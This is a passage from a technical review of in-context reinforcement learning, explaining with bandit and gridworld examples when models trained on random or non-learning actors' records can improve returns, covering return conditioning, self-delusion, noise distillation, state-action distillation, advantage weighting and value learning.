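Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any account of agency requires an observer to decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be said to have that goal. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. A fixed rule from observations to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does. Kenton and colleagues likewise accept that their results depend on which variables the observer includes.

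The planned test of the model largely determines which variables in the training data count as actions and rewards. The relevant action is the variable the model will set, and the relevant reward is the one the experimenter will measure.

In simulated annealing, what counts as an action depends on which part of the algorithm the model will take over. If the model will propose changes to a solution, the proposals are the actions, and the records come from a random actor in an environment that tends to keep improvements. If the model will decide which changes to keep, those decisions are the actions, and they depend on the score. If the model will do neither, the records are a sequence of solutions with no actor.

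### Hard cases

A thermostat log lists the temperature and the position of the heater switch every minute. The log is agentic, with the thermostat as a fixed expert, because another controller could take over the switch and the switching rule depends on the outcome. The designers chose that rule because they wanted a warm room. The thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, who note that its device and agent descriptions are about equally simple. If the switch jams, its position no longer depends on the outcome, and the log becomes non-agentic.

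A river flowing to the sea has no action variable and is non-agentic. When a landslide blocks it, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point of the dam. This resembles switching to a new means to the same end, but the water only moves downhill, whether or not that leads to the sea. The Jordan never reaches the ocean because it flows into the Dead Sea, which has no outlet.

**A ball settling in a bowl.** The ball ends up at the bottom from any starting point in the bowl, even after a push. It has no action variable either, so reliable convergence on one state does not require an agent. If the bowl contains thick syrup, the ball's speed is roughly proportional to the slope:

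dx/dt = −k · dU/dx,

where x is the ball's position, U its potential energy and k a constant. Gradient descent updates a weight θ by

θ ← θ − α · dL/dθ,

where L is the loss and α the step size. With small steps, these are the same rule. The mathematics therefore cannot separate passive dynamics from improvement without an agent. The difference is that the loss measures success at a task, while the ball's energy does not.

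A record of a loss curve and its parameter values is non-agentic if a model only has to predict how training will continue. If the model will instead choose the weight updates for a new network, the updates are actions that depend on the loss, and the same record is the history of a learning agent.

A chess game of random legal moves has an action variable, but it is non-agentic because the choices would be the same if checkmate lost the game. The record can still look purposeful in places. For example, a random player always gets out of check when it can, because the rules require it.

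Suppose an expert picks the best of five actions but sometimes picks one at random instead. On the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, a single decision scores 1.61 without noise, 0.38 if half the choices are random, and 0.02 if 90% are. The trajectory remains agentic until all the choices are random, but a model would need more data to detect the expert as the noise increases. If the noise falls from one episode to the next, the return rises even though nobody is learning.

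### Selection without an agent

Non-agentic data can still favour actions that lead to reward. Suppose a random actor pulls two arms equally often, and arm A pays out 80% of the time and arm B 20%. An experimenter deletes every pull that did not pay out, so 80% of the remaining pulls are of arm A. These pulls are non-agentic because the actor never chose an arm for its payout. But a model that learns to predict them and then acts on its predictions will win 68% of the time, compared with 50% for the actor, because the experimenter's filter favoured arm A. The effect would be the same if a model were trained on all the pulls and then used to predict which arm comes before a payout.

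Data can also come from an agent without being selected for the reward that matters. Suppose a walker in Dark Room always heads for the left wall and finds a way around anything in its path. The walker is an agent because its moves depend on an outcome it favours. But if the experimenter places the rewarded cell at random, the walker's moves contain no information about where that cell is, and a model that imitates them will keep walking to the left wall.

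## Why predicting an actor that ignores reward does not raise returns, and what can change that

A model trained on a random actor's records can learn exactly where the reward is and still choose no better than the actor did. The argument has three steps:

1. The log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true conditional distribution of the data.
2. A random actor's next action does not depend on past rewards.
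3. If an ideal predictor of that actor acts by sampling from its own predictions, it therefore acts at random too, on every task and after any amount of experience.

Identifying the task does not help, because the random actor takes each action with the same probability in every task. The mixture formula therefore reduces to that probability, just as it reduces to the source algorithm when the data are complete learning histories.

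Suppose again that one of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and that arm A has paid once and arm B has failed once. A model that predicts payouts as well as actions should now give A a 76% chance of paying and B a 24% chance. It should still predict that the actor is equally likely to choose either arm next, so if it acts on that prediction, it earns 0.5 per pull on average. After a hundred pulls, its payout forecasts are close to 80% and 20%, but it still earns 0.5 per pull. A model that predicts only the actions does not need to learn which arm is better, since it reaches the lowest possible loss, 0.69, by ignoring the context.

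The argument applies to any actor that ignores reward, including one with strong habits. Suppose half of the recorded actors always pull A and the other half always pull B. The best predictor picks the first arm at random, treats that pull as evidence of the actor's habit, and keeps pulling the same arm. If A and B are equally likely to be the better arm, this also earns 0.5 on average.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves a related limit that also applies to skilled actors. If every actor is equally likely to have made any given choice, the ideal predictor averages the actors' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best actor's.

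### Errors, unfamiliar contexts and low temperature

Trained models are not ideal predictors, and imperfection sometimes helps, as it did in the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues. In those experiments, however, the general solution also predicted the training data well. With a random actor, linking actions to rewards does not help a model predict the actions, so training does not push its errors towards the better arm. A link could arise by accident, perhaps because the same network also predicts rewards, but it could just as easily favour the worse arm.

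An experiment in *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough indication of what such errors do. It used a version of Key-to-Door in which the agent has to pick up a key in one room, pass through an empty room and reach a door in a third to get its only reward. Random actions succeeded in 3.1% of episodes. A model that imitated 1,000 episodes of random actions succeeded in 1.4%, and one that imitated 10,000 succeeded in 1.6%.

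The argument is also weaker for contexts that are rare in the training data. A random actor pulls arm A twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts, so a model's prediction after such a run depends on how the model generalises. However, a model deployed online starts with an empty context and chooses like the random actor, so it will rarely produce such a run on its own.

Lowering the sampling temperature at test time is a simple change that can raise returns, because it shifts probability towards the model's most likely actions. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on human chess games from Lichess, excluding games with players above a certain rating. Models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, but did not exceed the level of their training data at the ordinary temperature of 1. Weak players make different mistakes,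 so the most common move is often better than a typical player's move, and low temperature works like a majority vote. A model limited to 1500 did not surpass the level of its data, and Zhang and colleagues found that a lack of diversity in the games can prevent the improvement.

Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model favor its most probable action, but a uniformly random actor has no most common action to learn. If training error leads the model to give one of two arms a probability of 50.1%, then at a low enough temperature it will pull that arm almost every time, whether or not it is the better one.

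The result changes if the actor is not quite random. Suppose it deliberately picks the better arm in 1% of its pulls and picks at random in the rest. An ideal predictor that has identified the better arm gives it a probability of 50.5%. Sampling from the predictions then earns 0.503 per pull, but always taking the more probable arm earns 0.8. Even a slight dependence on reward is therefore enough to raise returns in theory, but a model might not learn it in practice, because predicting 50.5% instead of 50% lowers the loss by only 0.00005.

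### Conditioning on reward

Another way around the argument is to change the training target. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer does this by learning to predict the best action in place of the random actor's. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, keep the random data but train a transformer to estimate the value of each action. The target for an action's value is

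r + max Q(next history, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, Q is the model's own value estimate, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. At test time, the model takes the action with the highest estimate. On random data it did much better than a model that predicted the recorded actions. The performance guarantee depends on how well the data cover the relevant situations and actions, not on how much reward the recorded actions earned, so a random actor can be a good source. But the maximum is a form of selection for reward, and the model no longer just predicts the data.

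Conditioning on return leaves the prediction objective alone and changes the query. In the bandit, the ordinary query is which arm the random actor will pull next. The conditioned query is which arm the actor pulled, given that the pull paid 1. If A is the better arm, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | reward 1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A model that follows this prediction gets an average reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 per pull. Deleting all the unrewarded pulls from the training data gives the same gain, because conditioning on reward makes the same selection after training.

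An experimenter can then train a new model on these choices and condition on reward again. The probability of A rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or 94%, and the average reward to about 0.76. Each round multiplies the odds of A by four.

| How the model chooses, once it knows the arms | Chance of the better arm | Reward per pull |
|---|---|---|
| Samples its prediction of the random actor | 50% | 0.50 |
| Conditions on a reward of 1 | 80% | 0.68 |
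| Conditions again after refitting on those choices | 94% | 0.76 |
| Conditions once and takes the most probable arm | 100% | 0.80 |

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, study a general version of this refitting. Each round replaces the policy π with

π_new(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q over the policy's actions. For a single choice with a reward of 0 or 1, Q is the probability of a payout, so the rule is the same as conditioning on a reward of 1. The gain from one round is then the variance of Q divided by V. In the first round of the bandit this is 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18, which takes the average reward from 0.5 to 0.68. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the expected return never falls and that the policy converges to an optimal one,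 provided that rewards are positive and each update is exact.

The example has so far assumed that the model knows which arm is better. If it has to find out, conditioning on a payout makes it choose each arm in proportion to the payout it predicts for that arm. It starts at 50% for each arm, and after one payout from A and one failure from B it chooses A 76% of the time. As evidence accumulates, this probability approaches 80% and the average reward climbs from 0.5 towards 0.68, with the weights frozen. Conditioning on a payout can therefore, in principle, produce in-context reinforcement learning from a random actor's records, by supplying the selection for reward that the records lack.

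The Decision Transformer applies the same idea to longer tasks. During training, each step contains the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come in that episode, then the state, then the action. The model learns to predict the action from everything before it. At test time, the user sets a target return and, after each step, subtracts the reward just received from that target.

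In the three-room Key-to-Door task, where imitation had failed, this model succeeded in 71.8% of episodes after training on 1,000 random episodes, and in 94.6% after 10,000. Imitating only the successful episodes worked about as well, with success rates of 69.9% and 95.1%. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 nodes. When they favoured high returns, which meant short paths, its routes were close to the shortest possible. In 15.8% of cases the route did not appear in the training data, so the model had combined parts of different walks.

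In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, a dataset that reflects no player's skill. Against a random opponent, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, the model scored 0.57 on average when it moved first. When conditioned on winning, it scored 0.71, and two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.83.

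These experiments are good evidence that a suitable query can extract skilled choices from data on unskilled behavior. They do not demonstrate in-context reinforcement learning, because the models did not have to use earlier episodes to learn a new task.

Conditioning can also make a model too cautious. In a game described by Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. A random player who starts with a diamond wins a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of its winning games start with a heart. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then choose the other two diamonds. Its first choice reflects the random player's chance of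 winning after a diamond rather than its own.

Refitting helps here too. The conditioned model starts with a diamond in a third of its games, and these always win, so a diamond starts half of its winning games. Another round raises the share to two-thirds. Douglas and colleagues prove that such a process converges to an optimal policy if the initial policy gives every action some probability. But every refit changes the weights, so this is further training, not in-context learning.

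### When a high return comes from luck

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the conditioned policy as

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where β is the behaviour policy that produced the data and g is the target return. The formula increases the probability of actions that often led to exactly that return. It does not take into account what else those actions led to.

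Suppose a random actor chooses equally often between a certain return of 5 and a gamble that returns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. Every return of 10 in the data came from gambling, so a model conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles and averages 1, less than the random actor's average of 3. More data would not help, because the prediction is already correct.

This problem did not arise in the 0-or-1 bandit, even though its payouts also involved luck, because an arm's chance of reaching the target was also its average reward. With larger prizes, the two can differ. The rule analysed by Štrupl and colleagues weights actions by average reward, so it would choose the sure 5 five times out of six and earn 4.33 on average. The rule requires positive rewards, so this calculation replaces the gamble's zero with a tiny positive payment.

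In this example, a user who knew the odds could set the target to 5. But *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a case where targeting the best achievable return is not enough. One action always pays 1, while another pays 1 half the time but averages a loss of 2.5 overall. If the actor chose both equally often, a third of the returns of 1 came from the bad action. A model conditioned on 1 therefore takes the bad action a third of the time and loses 0.17 per attempt on average.

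Their remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories so that knowing a trajectory's group does not help predict the environment's chance outcomes. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the first example, this would put all gambles in one group with an average of 1 and all sure payments in another with an average of 5, so conditioning on the higher label would give the right choice. The table compares the best average return each method achieved, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

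| Task | Conditioning on return | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent whose play involves chance | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

*ACT* (2023) also attributes the failure to a label that mixes the agent's choices with chance. It proposes conditioning on an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average.

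Even without luck, the data have to contain the desired return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where H is the number of steps, ε limits how often a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the share of recorded episodes that reach the target. The shortfall disappears when ε is zero and α is positive. But if success requires one particular sequence of twenty choices between two actions, a random actor will find it about once in a million episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a fully deterministic task in which the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of steps. Methods that learn values can avoid this because they combine information from single steps and do not need a whole successful episode.

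### In-context exploration-exploitation

A conditioned model's predictions also depend on how often the recorded actor took each action. If an actor pulls the worse arm of the 80/20 bandit 80% of the time, its payouts come equally often from both arms, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.2, and a model conditioned on a payout assigns both arms equal probability.

Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024), in *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*, correct this bias by weighting the loss. Each recorded action counts in proportion to

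U(a) / π(a | o),

where π(a | o) is the probability with which the actor chose the action after observation o, and U(a) is the probability under uniformly random choice. In the example, pulls of the better arm have a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and pulls of the worse arm a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The conditioned model then chooses the better arm 80% of the time, as if the actor had been uniformly random. The correction requires knowledge of the actor's probabilities, and it does not remove the problem of luck.

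ICEE, the method of Dai and colleagues, also does not use learning histories. It joins independent episodes on the same task into one sequence, with 50 episodes for Dark Room and 20 for Key-to-Door. The actor in these episodes knew the goal and moved towards it, but made deliberate errors at a rate drawn at random for each episode. It did not learn, so later episodes were no better on average than earlier ones.

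Each episode is labelled 1 if its return is higher than that of every earlier episode in the sequence, and 0 otherwise. If returns never tied, the tenth episode would have a one-in-ten chance of being labelled 1, and a sequence of 50 would contain about 4.5 such episodes on average. At test time the label is always set to 1, so the model predicts the actions of an episode that beats everything in its context. Many routes could do this until the model reaches the goal by a slow route, after which mainly faster routes could. A second label, the return-to-go within the episode, is sampled from the model's own forecasts with a bias towards high values. After the episode, the true labels replace the requested ones, so the context does not record successes that never happened.

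ICEE solved new tasks in Dark Room and Key-to-Door within tens of episodes, whereas algorithm distillation needed hundreds. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the same episodes by ordinary action prediction, its returns were slightly below the actor's average. In another test, the actor moved left two-thirds of the time regardless of the goal, and the test goals were all on the right. ICEE clearly did better with the weights than without them.

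The results show that returns need not rise across a learning history if the query selects for improvement. The recorded actor knew where the goal was, so the results do not show that a random actor would be enough. In principle the method should also work with random actions, but in long tasks it would have few successful episodes to learn from.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

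Data from an actor that knows the task cause a different problem. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not given the prize's location, correctly assigns each box a 50% probability of being chosen. Given that the expert chose box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

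Now the model itself happens to pick box 1. Its context is the same as if the expert had picked that box, so it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model uses its own action as evidence about a fact that had no influence on that action.

In a longer task, the error can stop a model from learning. Ortega and colleagues consider a bandit with five arms, where the best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. Suppose the model tries arm 3 first and gets no reward. The probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But a model that treats its own pull as the expert's choice raises it to 33%, because the pull counts as evidence for arm 3 and outweighs the missing reward.

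The two calculations differ by one factor. With θ as the hidden task, a as the action and o as its outcome, they are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) means that the action is an intervention, set from outside the process that normally produces it. The model can learn about θ from the action's effects, but not from the choice of action. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each calculation. Two of the three runs settled mostly on a wrong arm when the model treated its actions as ordinary evidence, whereas all three came to favour the best arm when it treated them as interventions.

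Counterfactual teaching is a proposed method for training a model in this way. The model chooses an action and receives the task's response. The expert then shows what it would have done in that situation, and the loss compares the model's prediction with the expert's answer. The context therefore contains the model's own actions, while the targets come from the expert.

This requires an expert who can respond during training. With only recorded demonstrations, the model's action will often differ from the recorded one, and the rest of the record then doesn't show what would have followed the model's action. Another record may begin with the model's action but come from a different task. Ortega and colleagues conclude that more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem without assumptions about the hidden variable. They add that conditioning on a return can cause the same error, because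 the model treats the requested return as evidence about the task. In the gamble, for instance, the model would infer from a requested return of 10 that the draw will be lucky.

Retraining a model on its own attempts is a partial remedy, because it can correct false predictions without producing a better search. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same correct setting, and only the experts knew the correct settings of the other five. The model learned to predict that the lock would open after it set the last switches, even though it was guessing. Retraining it on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures, reduced the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

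A random actor's records do not cause this error, because they meet Lee and colleagues' compliance condition, which requires that no hidden knowledge of the task influenced the actions. A learning agent's records also meet it if they contain everything the agent used to choose its actions, and unlike a random actor's actions, the agent's respond to reward. Together, these two properties explain the success of algorithm distillation more specifically than the rising return alone.

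### Learning to experiment from passive records

Training on an expert's records can also avoid self-delusion if the expert starts without knowing the task and learns it by experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents purely by imitation on such records. Each task had five variables, A to E, which influenced one another in an unknown pattern. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects on the others. It then received a goal, such as maximizing E, and used its observations to choose the best intervention.

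D never influenced E in the training tasks, even indirectly, but in the test tasks E depended most strongly on D or on a path through D. The imitating agent, now making its own interventions, still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's strategy than to four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value of the goal variable. It had therefore learned a way of using experimental results that also worked for a causal link absent from its training data.

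A harder version had ten variables and a cue showing which five were relevant. The agent learned to test exactly those five, including in combinations it had never encountered in training.

In another environment, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the agent was not told which of these features determined the reward. It could change an object to make it unique in one feature, then pick it up to see whether that feature determined the reward. Imitation again taught a strategy that generalised to new combinations of features, but these agents also learned to predict written explanations of the results. Without the explanations, they did not learn or generalise as readily. A language model with 70 billion parameters, given four worked examples in its prompt, could extend the strategy to a feature that had not mattered in the examples, but only when the examples included explanations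 or reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that passively received data can include interventions as well as observations. Their data contained deliberate interventions, the outcomes, and examples of an expert using those outcomes to reach a goal. The tasks were also small, with few variables and no feedback loops.

In the five-variable tasks, the experimental phase was a fixed routine that did not depend on the results, so it required little from the actor. A random actor would run some of the same experiments, but five random choices cover all five variables only 3.8% of the time. Its records would also lack the second phase, in which the expert chooses interventions based on the experiments' results.

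## Records that improve without a learning agent

Algorithm distillation needs records of many agents learning by reinforcement, and several groups have looked for data that are easier to produce. Their experiments replace the learning agent with a fixed policy, a random actor or a search procedure. Each method still favours actions followed by higher reward. This preference may come from the order of the episodes, the label the model has to predict, the weight of each example in the loss, the target for a value estimate, or a comparison between two actions. How closely the data must resemble a learning agent's records depends on where the preference enters.

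### Fading out random actions

*Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2024) builds artificial learning histories from a demonstrator policy that never learns. At each step, a random action replaces the demonstrator's choice with probability ε, which starts at 1 and falls slightly after each action until it reaches 0. The last 10% of the record contains only the demonstrator's own choices, which made training more stable. A transformer then learns to predict the recorded actions, as in algorithm distillation.

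Selection for reward comes from both the order of the episodes and the demonstrator. In Dark Room and Key-to-Door, the demonstrator is a program that is given the goal's location and walks there. In Watermaze, it is an agent already trained with PPO. No agent learns during the record, but the demonstrator's choices carry information about the reward, and this information becomes clearer from episode to episode as the noise fades.

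Zisman and colleagues trained a model on 65 of Dark Room's 81 goals and tested it on the other 16. The model started with an empty context and learned to reach the new goals. In both Dark Room and Key-to-Door, it did about as well as a model trained on real learning histories, but a model trained on expert episodes without noise did not learn in context. Starting with ε at 0.5 made no difference, so the record does not have to begin with completely random actions.

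The researchers then stopped reducing the noise early, so that even the best episodes contained random actions. In Dark Room, ε never fell below 0.5, and the best policy in the data achieved about 40% of the optimal return. In all three environments, the trained model did much better than the best policy in its data.

| Environment | Average return of the best policy in the data | Return of the trained model | Gain |
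|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 | 120% |
| Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 | 74% |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 | 76% |

Accurate prediction alone cannot explain these gains. In the Dark Room records, at least half of the actions are random at every stage. A model that matched the data exactly and sampled from its predictions would act at random at least half the time, so it could not beat the demonstrator. Two explanations are likely. The model might pick its most probable action, which removes noise as a low temperature did in the chess experiments. Or it might continue the trend of falling noise beyond the lowest level in the data. Both would help only because the demonstrator's non-random moves lead to the goal.

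However, the trend is very faint. At the pace that worked best in Key-to-Door, ε fell by 7 × 10⁻⁶ per step, and the model's context held 160 steps. The share of random actions therefore fell by only about 0.1 percentage points across the context, too little to detect in four episodes. The model may have learned more from the variety of noise levels across the dataset than from any improvement within its context. Training on the same episodes in shuffled order would distinguish between these explanations.

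The closest existing comparison suggests that order matters. Dai and colleagues used an actor whose error rate had no trend, and ordinary action prediction from its records gave returns slightly below the actor's average. The evidence is weak because the two studies also differ in other ways, including how the noise changes within a context.

### The pace of improvement and rare successes

Artificial histories let an experimenter set the pace of improvement, which is hard to control in a real learning agent. Zisman and colleagues varied it in Key-to-Door by spreading the fade over different numbers of episodes per goal, using a demonstrator limited to half the optimal return. The model beat the demonstrator by the most with 2,000 episodes. Its margin was smaller with 200, 4,000 and 10,000.

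The evidence that a best pace of fading exists is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. According to Zisman and colleagues, a fast fade leaves too few exploratory actions in the data, because the episodes soon resemble the demonstrator's best. They suggest that a slow fade makes the improvement hard to detect, especially for a model with a short context. This second explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the improvement within one context is almost invisible even at 2,000 episodes.

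A weak demonstrator causes a different problem. Key-to-Door gives a reward of 1 for finding the key and another for opening the door. Zisman and colleagues compared demonstrators limited to 50%, 30% and 15% of the maximum performance, keeping the amount of data, the goals and the pace the same.

With the 30% demonstrator, whose average return was 0.6, the model still outperformed its data but struggled to find the door. With the 15% demonstrator, whose average return was 0.3, it learned only to collect the key. This is probably because these records contain too few examples of reaching the door. A lack of such examples also limits conditioning on return.

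### Sorting old episodes by return

If the order of episodes can supply the selection, an experimenter might simply rearrange existing records. In *Emergent Agentic Transformer from Chain of Hindsight Experience* (2023), Liu and Abbeel drew several episodes at random and sorted them from lowest to highest return. They set every episode's target to the highest return in the sequence, then trained a transformer to predict the actions.

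Sorting can create a link between action and reward even when the actor's choices did not depend on reward. Suppose a random actor pulls the 80/20 bandit twice, and the experimenter puts the higher-paying pull second, tossing a coin if they tie. In 75% of cases at least one pull pays, and the pull placed second then has an 80% chance of being of the better arm. In the other 25% neither pays, and the chance is 20%. The second pull is therefore of the better arm in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of cases, although the actor was equally likely to choose either arm.

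Liu and Abbeel presented their method as a way to combine information from several imperfect attempts. But Zisman and colleagues report a flaw in Liu and Abbeel's evaluation and conclude that it is unresolved whether the method can use existing demonstrations. The bandit calculation shows that sorting selects for reward, but it doesn't show that a model trained on sorted records learns to explore.

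### Labels from random trials

Episodes do not have to be in any particular order if the selection is in the labels. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer already worked this way, with optimal actions as labels for contexts that, as Chen and colleagues note, can come from any policy. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, replaced those labels with the results of random trials. They call the method state-action distillation, and it builds each training example as follows:

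1. A random actor produces the context, which need not be a complete episode.
2. The experimenter picks a query state at random.
3. From that state, the experimenter tries every available action once and lets the random actor continue for N steps after each.
4. The action whose trial earned the highest discounted return becomes the label.

The transformer then learns to predict the label from the context and the query state. A random actor makes every move in the data, but choosing the best-scoring action selects directly for reward. The method also needs an environment that the experimenter can restart from any state, so it cannot work from old logs alone.

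The number N is the trust horizon. It measures how much random experience is enough for the comparison to identify the best action with a given reliability. In a bandit, N is the smallest number of times that the actor has pulled any arm. Chen and Paternain prove that the best arm has the highest average payout with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ (8B² / Δ²) × log((1 + √(1 − δ)) / δ),

where B is the largest possible size of a reward and Δ is the gap between the average payouts of the best arm and the next best. For the 80/20 bandit, with B = 1 and Δ = 0.6, a reliability of 95% requires 82 pulls of each arm. If the gap were only 0.1, the bound would require 2,941.

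In a navigation task, the trial has to measure more than the immediate reward, because the value of a move also depends on what the actor does afterwards. Here the actor moves at random after the first move, so the method works only if the best first move for this actor is also the best for an expert. This holds in a room with one goal and no other reward, because starting nearer the goal helps both reach it sooner.

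Labels based on random trials can be wrong even with only two rewards. Chen and Paternain consider a row of five cells, with a reward of 1 for each step that ends in the leftmost cell and 0.9 for each step that ends in the rightmost. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.97 per step. For an expert in the rightmost cell, staying there is worth 0.9 / 0.03 = 30. Walking to the other end takes four moves but is worth 0.97³ / 0.03, or about 30.4, so the expert should leave. A random actor is unlikely to complete the walk, so staying looks better in random trials, and the label would be wrong however many trials the experimenter ran.

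This is why Chen and Paternain restrict the method to bandits and grids with a single goal. Some tasks with two rewards also satisfy the condition. In the same row of cells, random and expert play agree when the discount factor is 0.8, because the distant reward is then worth less than the near one.

Even with a single goal, a longer horizon is not always better. In Dark Room, the experimenters kept a query state only if at least one trial reached the goal within N steps, and preferred the action that got there fastest. A short horizon gives accurate labels, but only for states near the goal. Lengthening it covers more of the room, but a poor first move can then be preferred because the random actor happened to find the goal afterwards. In a 7×7 room, N = 7 worked best.

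Chen and Paternain trained several methods on uniformly random records and tested them on unseen tasks, with 39 goals for training and 10 for testing in the smaller Dark Room. Algorithm distillation did far worse than their method, state-action distillation, in every environment, as expected from the argument about actors that ignore reward. When it collected its own experience, state-action distillation came within 12.3% of a model trained on optimal labels, on average. That average mixes bandit regret with navigation returns, so the results for each environment are more informative. The two models performed similarly in the bandits and both Dark Rooms. In Miniworld, where the agent has to find one of four coloured boxes using camera images, state-action distillation performed only about half as well as the model trained on optimal labels.

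The Decision-Pretrained Transformer had already shown that returns don't have to rise in the records. These experiments show that the labels don't have to come from an optimal or trained policy either.

### Weighting the recorded actions

A less demanding approach keeps only the recorded actions but makes the better ones count for more. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, call their version the Decision Importance Transformer. Its loss is

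−Σ exp(A(s, a) / η) × log π(a | s, D),

where D is the context and π(a | s, D) is the model's probability for the recorded action a in state s. A(s, a) is the action's advantage over the recorded actor's average choice in that state. A smaller η increases the difference between the weights.

In the 80/20 bandit, a random actor gets an average reward of 0.5, so the two arms have advantages of 0.3 and −0.3. With η = 1, pulls of the better arm have a weight of 1.35 and pulls of the worse arm 0.74. An ideal model that has identified the arms then picks the better one 65% of the time, compared with 99.8% when η = 0.1. Dong and colleagues show that this weighting is equivalent to maximising the advantage minus a penalty, proportional to η, for departing from the recorded policy.

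The data don't include advantages, and each task may have only a few episodes. Dong and colleagues therefore train two more transformers to estimate values from the context, using the rewards that followed each step in the record. These transformers can use patterns learned on other tasks to improve their estimates for a given task. The trained policy needs neither the advantage weights nor a target return to choose an action.

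Their bandit experiment is especially informative because its recorded actors ignored reward. Each actor had arbitrary preferences among 20 arms, sometimes with a strong habit of pulling one randomly chosen arm. No label identified the best arm, and only the weights favored some of the recorded data over the rest. The trained model still did better online than UCB and Thompson sampling on new bandits. This is partly because the tasks were linear bandits with ten hidden numbers, so the model could learn during training how the arms were related, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

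In Dark Room, the recorded actor took the optimal action with some probability and a random one otherwise, and its average return was below 30% of the optimum. The weighted model improved over 40 online episodes on unseen goals and overtook algorithm distillation, while the same model without weights performed poorly. Both versions used the same records, so comparing them isolates the effect of the weights better than comparing with another method would. The robot-control experiments provide less evidence about whether the records must come from a learning agent, because their data came from SAC's learning runs.

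Dong and colleagues think a model is highly unlikely to infer near-optimal actions from random trajectories alone. They expect the recorded actors to earn reasonable rewards, at least outside bandits. Chen and Paternain's results partly fit this view. On purely random records, the weighted method was the best of the existing methods they tested, but state-action distillation earned 41.7% more in the smaller Dark Room when both methods collected their own experience.

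### Learning values from random records

Advantage weighting scores an action by what the recorded actor did next, so a good move gets little weight if the actor usually failed to follow it up. The value-learning method of Lin and colleagues avoids this by using a maximum in its training target, so that a move's value reflects the best continuation the model can estimate. In the row of five cells, the model could then assign a higher value to leaving the smaller reward than to staying. The method selects again at test time, when it chooses the action with the highest estimated value.

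In Dark Room, Lin and colleagues compared the full method with two altered versions. One used the returns that followed each recorded action as its targets, which removed the maximum from the targets, but it still chose the highest-valued action at test time. The other kept the maximum but removed the context.

| Version | Average return after training on random data | After training on expert data |
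|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.46 | 18.29 |
| Recorded returns as targets | 9.33 | 13.77 |
| No context | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The version without context almost never found the reward, which confirms that the model used the context to identify the task. The results with recorded returns suggest that choosing the highest value at test time helps considerably on its own, and that using the maximum in the target helps further. The size of this further improvement is uncertain because the two versions' 95% intervals overlap on random data, and the intervals measure variation between test episodes, not between separately trained models.

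These results weaken Dong and colleagues' doubt about random data. Value learning reached a high return without an expert, optimal labels, or environment restarts from chosen states.

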